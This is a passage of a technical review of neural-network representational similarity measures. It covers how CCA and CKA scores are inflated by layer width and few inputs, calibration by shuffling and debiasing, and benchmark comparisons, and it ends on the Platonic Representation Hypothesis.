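CCA scores are inflated even below this limit. If two unrelated layers have Gaussian activations, the average squared canonical correlation is about $p_2/(n-1)$, where $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 512 neurons in each layer, this average is 0.50. Linear regression scores are similarly inflated by the width of the predicting layer. With the same number of inputs, 512 unrelated neurons would explain about half the variance in any target. Testing the regression on new inputs reveals this error, but CCA scores are usually computed on the same inputs used to fit the weighted sums.

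Beyond the limit, the scores of CCA variants depend on how they average the correlations. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with unrelated data, mean CCA peaked when the width $p$ was close to the number of inputs $n$, then fell in proportion to $n/p$. Dividing the sum of $n-1$ perfect correlations by a growing width would produce this fall. PWCCA stayed near its maximum. SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduced each layer to a fixed small number of dimensions.

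### The score that unrelated layers get

CKA and Procrustes distance can still distinguish between representations when neurons outnumber inputs, because some invertible maps change their scores. But their null baselines, the average scores they give to unrelated representations, rise with width.

For linear CKA, the baseline follows from the covariances between neurons. Take two unrelated layers of widths $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose neurons are independent and have variance 1. The true covariance between any neuron in one layer and any neuron in the other is zero, but in a sample of $n$ inputs its square averages $1/(n-1)$. Gröger and colleagues add this up over all pairs of neurons:

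$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{(n-1)^2}\right]=\frac{p_1p_2}{n-1}$$

The denominator of CKA compares each layer with itself. For Gaussian activations, the $p_1$ variances contribute about $p_1$, and sampling error adds $p_1(p_1+1)/(n-1)$:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|X^\top X\|_F^2}{(n-1)^2}\right]=p_1+\frac{p_1(p_1+1)}{n-1}=\frac{p_1(n+p_1)}{n-1}$$

Dividing the first expression by the square root of the product of the two self-similarity terms gives

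$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{null}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{n+p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{n+p_2}}$$

For two layers of equal width $p$, the baseline is $p/(n+p)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, it is 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. Gröger and colleagues give the baseline as order $p/n$. That is accurate only when the width is well below the number of inputs, because CKA cannot exceed 1.

Mutual k-NN has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated and are compared on $n$ inputs, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore also $k/(n-1)$, regardless of the networks' widths. For $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. A researcher can use the same $k$ in every comparison, but can't do the same with width because the architecture fixes it.

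Gröger and colleagues expect Procrustes distance to behave like CKA. But when the width $p$ is well below the number of inputs $n$, random-matrix theory gives a baseline Procrustes similarity of about $0.85\sqrt{p/n}$, which at first rises faster with width than CKA's baseline. At width 80 with 1,024 inputs, the baseline is about 0.24 for Procrustes similarity and 0.07 for CKA. RSA, unlike the other global measures, has a baseline near zero because it correlates only the distances between different inputs. CKA also includes each input's inner product with itself. In a very wide random layer, these self-products dominate the table of inner products, so any two such tables look alike.

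Real activations have lower baselines because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The formula for CKA still holds approximately if the effective dimension $d$ replaces the width. A layer with 4,096 neurons but an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of 0.05 instead of 0.80. The figures for equal variance are therefore close to a worst case, but width still has an effect. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 images. They measured the score that shuffled data rarely exceeded, and it rose with the combined width of the two layers (Pearson correlation 0.88).

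### How width reverses a ranking

The same calculation works for layers that share a real signal. If two layers of width $p$ have equal variance in all directions, and their linear CKA with unlimited inputs would be $c$, the expected score on $n$ inputs is about

$$\frac{n\,c+p}{n+p}$$

This is a weighted average of the true value and 1, and the weight on 1 grows with width. Compare a pair of layers of width 768 whose true CKA is 0.5 with an unrelated pair of width 4,096:

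| Number of inputs | Narrow pair, true CKA 0.5 | Wide pair, unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2,560 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

With 1,024 inputs, CKA ranks the unrelated pair above the narrow pair, as it would for any narrow pair with a true CKA below 0.65. Mutual k-NN would give the unrelated pair about 0.01 and rank it lower, so the two measures would disagree only because there were too few inputs. Above 2,560 inputs, CKA ranks the pairs correctly. If the effective dimensions were 25 and 50 instead, the baselines would be 0.02 and 0.05, and only nearly tied pairs could change places.

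In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the effect of width by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. The formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

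They then compared two image classifiers with fMRI recordings from three people who had viewed the same 720 kinds of object. CKA was only slightly higher when the brain responses matched the images than when the responses were shuffled. With recordings from magnetic sensors outside the head, shuffling made no difference. The brain regions also differ in size. The primary visual cortex has 997 recorded points on average, and one face-selective region has 112. If the points were independent, the larger region's baseline would be about twice as high for every layer of the classifier. Neighbouring points in a brain are correlated, so the real difference is probably smaller.

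### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while networks with 80 and 40 layers give 3,200. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance. Gröger and colleagues prove that if chance scores have mean $\mu$ and their upper tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's with spread $\sigma$, then

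$$\mathbb E[\text{best of } M \text{ pairs}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. The bound holds even if the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, as they usually are. Such correlation makes the search less inflating because it reduces the number of effectively separate comparisons. In simulations with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

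When there are many inputs, chance fluctuation alone is a fairly small problem in a layer search. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 3,200 about 3.6. For linear CKA between unrelated Gaussian layers with 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.001, so even the highest of 3,200 scores would exceed the mean by less than 0.01.

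Layer search distorts similarity scores more when layers have different chance baselines. Suppose the effective dimension is 20 in some layers of both networks and 300 in others. Chance alone then gives CKA scores between 0.02 and 0.23, and the search tends to pick the layers with the highest baseline. A deeper network is more likely to contain such layers, and it is often wider too.

### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

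Instead of deriving a baseline for each measure, Gröger and colleagues estimate it by breaking the correspondence between inputs. They developed the method to re-examine claims that vision and language models converge, but it works with any similarity measure. For one pair of layers, it has five steps:

1. Compute the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that row 5 no longer refers to the same input in both, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
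3. Put the observed score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
4. Compute a p-value as the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s$, plus one, divided by 201.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes zero and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

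In the example with 1,024 inputs, the narrow pair scores 0.71 and its threshold is just above 0.43, so its calibrated score is very close to the true value of 0.5. The wide pair's calibrated score is usually zero. Calibration therefore restores the correct order without more inputs.

Calibration recovers the true CKA less exactly when the two layers have different effective dimensions. If the variances are equal in all directions, the calculation gives a calibrated score of only about 0.82 times the true CKA for a layer of width 768 paired with one of width 4,096. A pair with a true CKA of 0.4 would then score 0.40 if both layers had width 768, but 0.33 if one had width 4,096. Calibration can therefore create a small ranking error in a pool of mixed widths. It also gives zero to every pair below the threshold, so it cannot rank those pairs against each other.

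If the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the researcher must repeat the search for every shuffle. Each time, they apply the same reordering of inputs to every layer of the second network, recompute the whole grid of scores and record the highest. The threshold comes from these highest scores. Using the same reordering for every layer preserves the correlations between a network's own layers. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work; in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, the result still rose with depth. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took only 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mutual k-NN. CCA and Procrustes distance take longer because every shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

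The guarantee that at most 5% of unrelated pairs will exceed the threshold depends on exchangeability, which means that if the networks are unrelated, reordering the inputs must not change the probability of the data. This condition fails if the inputs come in groups, such as ten frames from each of 100 videos. Both networks will probably place frames from one video close together, and free shuffling destroys that grouping, so the threshold is too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the groups. Reordering inputs within each group tests whether the networks agree about frames within a video, and reordering whole groups tests for agreement between videos.

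### Debiased CKA

Linear CKA also has an analytical correction. Its baseline comes mainly from the diagonals of the two tables of inner products, where each input meets itself. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. With $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the two tables without their diagonals and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it replaces each term of CKA with

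$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

The debiased score averages close to zero for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. When Murphy and colleagues applied it, the random matrices scored zero at every width, and so did the shuffled brain recordings. The correctly ordered fMRI data kept a small positive score. Only the debiased version reproduced an earlier finding that early visual regions best match the early layers of a classifier and later regions match later layers. The correction therefore lowered the scores and also changed which layer ranked first for a region. With either version, scores for the magnetic recordings were indistinguishable from chance, possibly because the data were noisy.

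In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, where the layers had the same width, debiased CKA and calibrated CKA were nearly equal. When widths differ, debiased CKA should be more accurate because it corrects the numerator and the denominator separately. However, it does not correct other measures or the false similarity caused by layer search.

Debiasing corrects for having too few inputs, but not for having too few neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that recording only some of a population's neurons makes debiased CKA too low. If the populations have effective dimensions $d_a$ and $d_b$, and a researcher records $q_a$ and $q_b$ neurons, then on average

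$$\text{debiased CKA}\approx\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{d_a-1}{q_a}\right)\left(1+\frac{d_b-1}{q_b}\right)}}$$

Two perfectly matched populations of effective dimension 300 get a score of 0.40 with 200 neurons sampled from each, and 0.14 with 50. The bias can reverse a ranking of brain regions if one region has more dimensions or fewer electrodes than another. The estimator that Chun and colleagues propose also removes the terms that pair a neuron with itself, and in their simulations it recovered a score near 1 from few neurons.

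Whether this second correction suits artificial networks depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher who has recorded every neuron in a layer has no missing neurons to correct for. Gröger and colleagues found that when two noisy layers shared a signal, the estimator stayed near its maximum of 1, far above debiased CKA. That score may be the right answer to Chun and colleagues' question, because noise that is independent in each neuron averages out over an infinite population, leaving only the signal.

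The two papers even classify similar data differently. Chun and colleagues generate neurons as random weighted sums of shared Gaussian inputs and call two such populations perfectly aligned, because infinitely many of these neurons would preserve every inner product between inputs. Gröger and colleagues pass shared Gaussian inputs through two independent random networks, call the outputs unrelated, and report calibrated scores of zero. For linear networks, Chun and colleagues' formula predicts scores near zero when the inputs have far more dimensions than the layers have neurons. It predicts about 0.5 when the two numbers are equal, and shuffling would not remove that similarity.

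### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two random networks can also score as similar because both preserve similarities among the inputs. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of an image classifier. On 20 photographs, their first layers had a CKA of 0.99. The original classifier and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs scored lower, at 0.95.

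To correct for this, they build a table $K^0$ of inner products between the raw inputs and subtract the part of each network's table $K$ that it can predict:

$$K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

They remove any negative eigenvalues from the two remainders, then compute CKA between the remainders. For RSA, they use tables of distances, which don't need this step. The corrected CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, which reverses their order. The corrected scores may still include some chance similarity, because they were computed from only twenty images with the biased form of CKA.

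In larger tests, Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on small photographs with one trained on a larger collection. They counted a pair as recognisably similar if it scored above the normal range for random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every trained pair met this threshold with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none did when the random networks came from adding noise, and 28% did when they came from shuffling weights. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% met it with either version. The deeper layers depend less directly on the pixels, and networks trained on different classes may really differ there.

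Cui and colleagues also tested the measures on models whose correct order was known. They added increasing amounts of noise to copies of a classifier, so each copy should be closer to the original than the next, noisier one. Across 19 kinds of corrupted image, neighbouring copies were significantly separated in the right order in 18% of cases with CKA and 29% with corrected CKA. The correction raised the figure for RSA from 16% to 23%. It therefore reduces the effect of the choice of inputs, but most of that effect remains.

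Correction made a larger difference for a language model fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. Cui and colleagues expected languages less like English to change the model more. The rank correlation between the languages' similarity to English and the fine-tuned models' similarity to the original was −0.36 under CKA and 0.92 after correction, though the comparison included only four languages.

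The effect of input similarity remains even with unlimited inputs, so it is not a sampling error, and comparing against shuffled data does not remove it. Correcting for it makes sense if a researcher wants to know what training added, but not if they want to know whether the two layers arrange the inputs alike. The correction also needs a single table of similarities between inputs, which is hard to define when one network receives images and the other captions.

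### Noise and the size of the training set

The number of training examples can change similarity too, but by changing the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy datasets generated by the same rule. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. If $S$ is the signal-to-noise ratio and $t$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, then

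$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+\frac{1}{t-1}}\ \text{ for } t>1,\qquad \rho=\frac{t\,S}{S+\frac{1}{1-t}}\ \text{ for } t<1$$

With $S=5$, the correlation is 0.36 at $t=0.5$, falls to zero as $t$ approaches 1, and rises to 0.83 at $t=2$. Near $t=1$ the network has only just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, so small differences in noise lead to very different solutions. The derivation assumes that the two datasets vary along the same directions, but simulations matched its results.

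Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and in classifiers trained on real data. They didn't use CKA but measured how well nearest neighbours in one network predict distances in the other, so their results don't show how much the dip would vary between measures. They also found that networks with lower error on new data were not always more alike. A fall in similarity as the training set grows can therefore be real, in which case debiasing or adding test inputs should not remove it.

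### Disagreements that survive correction

Calibration can change a ranking only if the pairs have different thresholds, because subtracting the same threshold from every score and rescaling preserves their order, apart from ties at zero. Two measures that disagree about networks of the same width and effective dimension will therefore usually still disagree after calibration. The effective dimensions of representations A, B, C and D differ but are all below 10, so with 1,024 inputs the CKA baselines are below 0.01. The CKA scores are so close to 1 that rescaling barely changes them, so CKA would still give the order B, D, C, whereas Procrustes similarity gives C, B, D.

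Correcting for width can even reduce agreement between measures. Width inflates both CKA and Procrustes similarity, so in a pool of mixed widths the two measures share a trend unrelated to what the networks learned. Without that trend, they may agree less than the raw scores suggested. Correction is more likely to increase agreement between CKA and mutual k-NN, because width inflates CKA but not mutual k-NN.

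Calibration also leaves deep networks with an advantage when they have real matches. A network with more layers is more likely to have one that closely matches some layer of another network, and shuffling removes only the part of the best score that chance could produce. Comparing layers at fixed relative depths avoids the search, but it can miss the layers that match best.

Shuffling does expose some misleading scores that have little to do with width, such as the one from the very narrow kernel that failed to detect the shift between two cubes of points. That kernel's table held little besides each input's similarity to itself, so shuffling the inputs would leave it nearly unchanged, and the calibrated score would be close to zero.

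A researcher can find out how much of the disagreement between two measures comes from estimation error by computing their agreement on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 inputs drawn from the same collection. If the agreement keeps changing as the sample grows, the smaller samples were distorting at least one ranking. If it settles at a low value, more inputs of the same kind probably won't make the measures agree.

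## Whether behaviour or model family can show which ranking is right

A researcher who damages copies of a layer knows how the copies should rank, but nobody knows the right ranking for separately trained networks. Several groups have therefore judged similarity measures by outside criteria, such as behaviour and model family. Under the behaviour criterion, networks that give similar outputs should get high similarity scores. Under the model family criterion, networks that share an architecture and a training method should score higher with one another than with other networks. The two criteria favour different measures, and the best measure under either one can change with the networks and the inputs.

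### Similar outputs as the standard

Bo and colleagues scored their 19 vision networks with eight measures and also compared the networks' behaviour. To compare behaviour, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, mostly from the next-to-last layer. They compared the classifiers' outputs on held-out images in nine ways, such as whether two classifiers got the same images wrong or confused the same classes. They did this for 20 sets of images. Seventeen sets show everyday objects, mostly in altered form, such as silhouettes or photographs with added noise. The other three require the classifier to tell apart textures, flowers or faces.

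To see which differences between networks each measure responds to, they used d-prime, which expresses the gap between two groups of scores in standard deviations:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

The test of whether a measure separates trained from untrained networks compares scores for pairs of trained networks ("within") with scores for pairs of one trained and one untrained network ("between"). Procrustes distance had a d-prime of 3.73 on this test, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Soft matching best separated convolutional networks from transformers, with a d-prime of 1.61.

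All nine behavioural comparisons separated trained from untrained networks with a d-prime of at least 1.68, but none separated the two architectures with a d-prime above 0.61. If behaviour is the standard, a good measure should separate trained from untrained networks much more strongly than it separates architectures. Bo and colleagues then correlated each measure's scores with behavioural similarity across the pairs of networks. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA. They attribute linear predictivity's low value to its flexibility. A trained network's activations can predict an untrained network's quite well, so the pair can score highly despite behaving very differently.

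CCA's low value may simply be due to too few images. Ten of the 13 trained layers that Bo and colleagues list have at least 2,048 neurons, but none of their image sets has more than 1,500 images. With fewer images than neurons, mean CCA no longer reflects what the networks learned. Most of these CCA scores are therefore uninformative unless Bo and colleagues first reduced the layers' dimensions, a step their formula for CCA doesn't include.

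Bo and colleagues also argue that behaviour is a dependable standard because the nine behavioural comparisons correlate with one another at 0.85 on average, whereas the similarity measures correlate at only 0.58. Some of that consistency is automatic, because all nine start from the same classifiers, and two of them, Hamming distance and the agreement score, count the same disagreements and therefore correlate perfectly.

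### Trained and random networks in one pool

Yamins and Nayebi object to this study. They point out that its pool contains many networks with random filters and low performance, and argue that this is why RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than ridge regression, the method behind linear predictivity. They don't mention Procrustes distance, but their objection would apply to it too. They expect regression to track behaviour better than RSA and CKA among networks that all perform a hard task well, because such networks should differ mainly in features that don't affect the task, such as duplicate neurons, which change RSA and CKA scores but not regression scores. They have not tested this prediction.

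Some arithmetic shows how much the random networks could matter. If 13 of the 19 networks are trained and six are random, as the list of layers suggests, there are 78 pairs of trained networks and 78 pairs with one of each. Suppose a measure separates these two kinds of pair with a d-prime of $d_1$, behaviour separates them with a d-prime of $d_2$, and within each kind the two are unrelated. Ignoring the 15 pairs of random networks, their correlation is then about

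$$r\approx\frac{d_1}{\sqrt{d_1^2+4}}\cdot\frac{d_2}{\sqrt{d_2^2+4}}$$

| Measure | Correlation from the split alone, $d_2=1.68$ | Correlation from the split alone, $d_2=3$ | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CCA | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The value of 1.68 comes from the weakest behavioural comparison, so the true $d_2$ is probably higher. The split between trained and untrained networks could therefore account for nearly all of Procrustes distance's lead. The correlation with behaviour adds little to the earlier comparison of trained and untrained networks, and it is weak evidence about how to rank trained networks.

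This supports the first half of the objection but not the prediction that regression would do better without the random networks. Recomputing the correlations over the 78 trained pairs would test that prediction, but neither paper reports doing so. Meenakshi Khosla, last author on the study by Bo and colleagues, commented on a draft of the objection, but the group does not appear to have published a reply.

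A partial test comes from *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024). They correlated similarity scores with differences in output among trained networks that differed only in seed. In their three worked examples, on a graph, a set of sentences and a set of photographs, the correlations were 0.48, 0.02 and 0.21 for linear regression, 0.58, 0.48 and 0.30 for CKA, and 0.63, 0.44 and 0.12 for RSA. CKA correlated more strongly than regression in all three, and RSA did in the first two. These results count somewhat against the prediction, but they aren't decisive, because networks that differ only in seed are a narrow pool and the tasks may not be hard enough for the theory to apply.

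### Six tests in three domains

ReSi covers 24 measures and 14 architectures, which process graphs, language or images. One test checks whether a measure rates two networks as less similar the more their accuracies differ, and another does the same for their outputs on individual inputs. Three others use groups of five networks and check whether a measure rates networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels were random, how reliably an artificial "shortcut" feature indicated the label, or how much the researchers altered the training inputs to make the networks more robust. The last test checks whether a measure rates a network's layers as less similar the further apart they are.

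No measure led in all three domains. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision. Procrustes distance was always in the top half, which fits its steady results in Ding and colleagues' comparisons with probe accuracy.

The ranking of the measures also changed from test to test within one domain. The table gives results for BERT on film-review sentences. The first and last columns are rank correlations, and the other three show how well a measure separated the groups, where 1 is perfect. Guessing would give about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

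| Measure | Output differences | Random labels | Shortcuts | Altered training inputs | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Norm difference | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Linear regression | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
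| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Jaccard similarity and the norm difference, which gave conflicting results for Falcon, also conflict here. The norm difference is far better than Jaccard similarity at separating networks by the share of random labels, but far worse at separating them by their use of shortcuts. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would wrongly expect the same measure to do better on the other.

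PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly, but its scores correlate negatively with output differences. The small number of inputs may again be part of the reason. The validation set has only 872 sentences, barely more than the 768 neurons in each layer, and having so few inputs relative to neurons inflates CCA scores.

Preprocessing alone can also decide whether a measure passes. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one of which scales each representation to the same overall size. On one graph dataset, the scaled version correlated with output differences at 0.63 and the unscaled version at −0.18. In the random-label test on BERT, the unscaled version did better, scoring 0.86 against 0.49. The amount of random labelling apparently affects the size of the activations, and scaling removes that difference.

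The group tests assume that networks in the same group resemble one another, which may not always be true. Networks that memorise random labels, for example, could each do so in a different way. A measure that gives two such networks a low similarity score would do worse on the tests, even though the score might be accurate. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their networks behaved as intended, but acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns and that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently inside.

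### Separating model families

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) judged four measures by how well they separate six families of vision networks, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers. Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to seven measures in a comparison of 35 vision networks. The two studies use the same families, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The table shows the 2026 results beside those of Bo and colleagues. A dash marks a value that the study's text doesn't give.

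| Measure | Trained and untrained networks (d-prime) | Correlation with behaviour | Six families (d-prime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | – | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | – | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | – | – | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | – | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | – | 1.02 |
| Mean CCA | 0.57 | 0.22 | – |

RSA, CKA and Procrustes rank in the opposite order on behaviour and on model family. RSA and CKA are nearly tied on family, but Procrustes drops from first on behaviour to a clear third on family. Part of the drop may be because Wu and colleagues score Procrustes alignment differently. But the two criteria also conflict, because convolutional networks and transformers behaved much alike in Bo and colleagues' tests. A measure that separates them sharply therefore does well on family but matches behaviour less closely.

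The d-prime values overstate how well the measures separate model families. If the scores were normally distributed, a d-prime of 3.95 would mean that a within-family pair outscores a between-family pair 99.7% of the time. In the 2025 study, where RSA also had a d-prime of 3.95, Wu and colleagues measured this rate over all pairs together and found 93% for RSA, 90% for soft matching and Procrustes, and 81% for linear predictivity. Their d-prime is an average over pairs of families, so it can be high even when within-family and between-family scores overlap across the full set of pairs. A family separation of 2.09 is weak only compared with the other measures.

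Another version of the family test gave a different result. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) describes earlier work by Han and colleagues, who treated one network's activations as if they were brain data and tested which candidate network matched them best. When the candidates included the right architecture, CKA ranked it first, while regression missed it in a few cases. When the right architecture was absent, CKA was somewhat more likely than regression to pick a network from the wrong family.

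The family labels are also open to question because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, they rest on human intuition and networks from different families may converge. When Wu and colleagues combined all seven measures into one score in the later study, self-supervised ResNets grouped with self-supervised transformers rather than with supervised ResNets. The combined score still separated the six families with a d-prime of 12.42, about three times that of the best single measure. This doesn't prove that the combined score is more accurate, because the method repeatedly averages each network's similarities over its nearest neighbours. The averaging tightens any clusters the measures share, whether or not those clusters reflect something important.

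### Shared information or insensitive measures

Linear predictivity, SVCCA and PWCCA compare the information that a weighted sum of neurons can extract, and all three separated the families weakly. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the families share this information or the measures fail to detect differences in it.

All 35 networks in this pool learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so a linear classifier could probably extract much the same classes from each of them. Linear predictivity scores are also fairly uniform across the pool, as one would expect if most pairs shared most of this information.

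However, linear predictivity also failed to separate trained networks from random ones, whose behaviour clearly differs, so high scores across families can't establish that the families share what they learned. Avitan and Golan found a related weakness. They linearly transformed the representations of 20 vision models to fit millions of human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then simulated judgements from each fitted model, refitted all 20 to the simulated data, and checked whether the model that produced the data predicted it best. It did in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with millions of judgements. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so linear fitting preserves much of what distinguishes the models. But the errors consistently favoured certain models, and more data didn't remove them.

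The CCA measures probably separate families weakly because their scores are noisy, rather than because of shared information. Wu and colleagues describe the scores as noisy, with no stable clusters, whereas shared information should make them uniformly high. Noise increases the spread in the denominator of d-prime, which lowers d-prime even if the families really differ. PWCCA can also detect lost information, since it was the first measure to detect deleted components in BERT. It more likely gives too much weight to small components that vary from one network to the next.

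Shared information therefore seems a reasonable explanation for the linear predictivity results among trained networks, while noise seems a better explanation for the CCA results. Researchers could test this by adding networks trained to discard particular information, such as colour. If linear predictivity fell for pairs that differ in colour information but stayed high across families, that would support the shared-information explanation.

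### Why success on one criterion doesn't carry over

Behaviour and model family are each unaffected by some changes to a representation, so testing measures against either one favours those that ignore the same changes. A rotation can leave a network's outputs unchanged while erasing the tuning of individual neurons, which can differ between families. Soft matching responds to that tuning and Procrustes distance does not, which may be why soft matching distinguishes families better. This does not show that soft matching is also the better guide to outputs.

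To suit a criterion, a measure must share its invariances and also give weight to the directions the criterion depends on. Invertible linear maps don't affect CCA or a linear classifier with unrestricted weights, so on invariances alone CCA should have tracked the behaviour of Bo and colleagues' classifiers best. Apart from the shortage of images, the likely reason it didn't is how it weights directions. Most of their image sets have 16 classes, so a classifier's choices depend on at most 15 directions, while CCA averages over hundreds or thousands. Those 15 directions probably carry a large share of the variance in trained networks, so CKA and Procrustes distance give them more weight.

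Behaviour also tests a measure in only one direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compared a similarity score with how closely two networks' accuracies matched. As similarity approached 1, the chance that one network had at least about 95% of the other's accuracy also approached 1. But accuracies often matched when similarity was low. A high score for two networks that behave differently is therefore evidence against using the measure to infer behaviour. A low score for two that behave alike may be correct, because they may compute the same outputs in different ways. Correlating similarity scores with behaviour counts both cases against the measure. Bo and colleagues accept that a measure can disagree with behaviour and still be valid.

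### Whether any measure fails everywhere

If validity depended entirely on the use, no measure could be bad for every purpose. In ReSi's worked examples, none of the 24 measures does badly on every test. Even the magnitude difference, which compares only a single number for the size of each representation, perfectly separated image networks by the share of random labels in their training. But on the same kind of network, it correlated with output differences at −0.38 and with layer order at −0.37. Two layers can have the same magnitude and arrange their inputs in completely different ways, so a perfect result on one test doesn't show that a measure compares representations in any useful sense.

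Linear predictivity and the CCA measures come closest to failing every test, but they still have uses. PWCCA was the best of three measures at predicting how fine-tuned BERT models would differ on misleading sentence pairs. Bo and colleagues still consider linear predictivity valuable for controlling neural activity and for brain–computer interfaces, where accurate prediction matters more than whether the model works as the brain does.

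The low values for these measures are also not independent evidence against them. Correlation with behaviour largely reflects how well a measure separates trained from untrained networks, and the two studies of model family share their networks. Using too few inputs would affect all of a study's CCA results.

Some calculations, however, produce rankings that carry no information about outputs, model families or anything the networks learned. Examples are mean CCA when both layers have more neurons than there are inputs, and CKA with a very narrow kernel. A researcher can detect both faults by shuffling the inputs, without choosing a criterion for which ranking is right.

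## What the disagreements mean for claims that networks converge

Researchers also use similarity measures to argue that networks become more alike as they improve, a claim best known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The argument depends on a trend across models, and two measures can show the same trend because they share an error.

### The claim and the evidence for it

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities, such as images and text, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one event, and a network that learns enough from either kind should come to represent the event. Huh and colleagues expect this convergence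 because few representations can serve many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

They also derive convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occurred close together in time from observations drawn at random. With enough data, the inner product of its activations for observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

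$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. An image network and a text network then have the same table of inner products, apart from a constant that centring removes, so their linear CKA would be exactly 1. The derivation therefore predicts agreement about the whole table, which is a much stronger result than shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues offer it as one candidate for what networks converge to, and they accept that it holds strictly only when both modalities carry the same information. No picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example.

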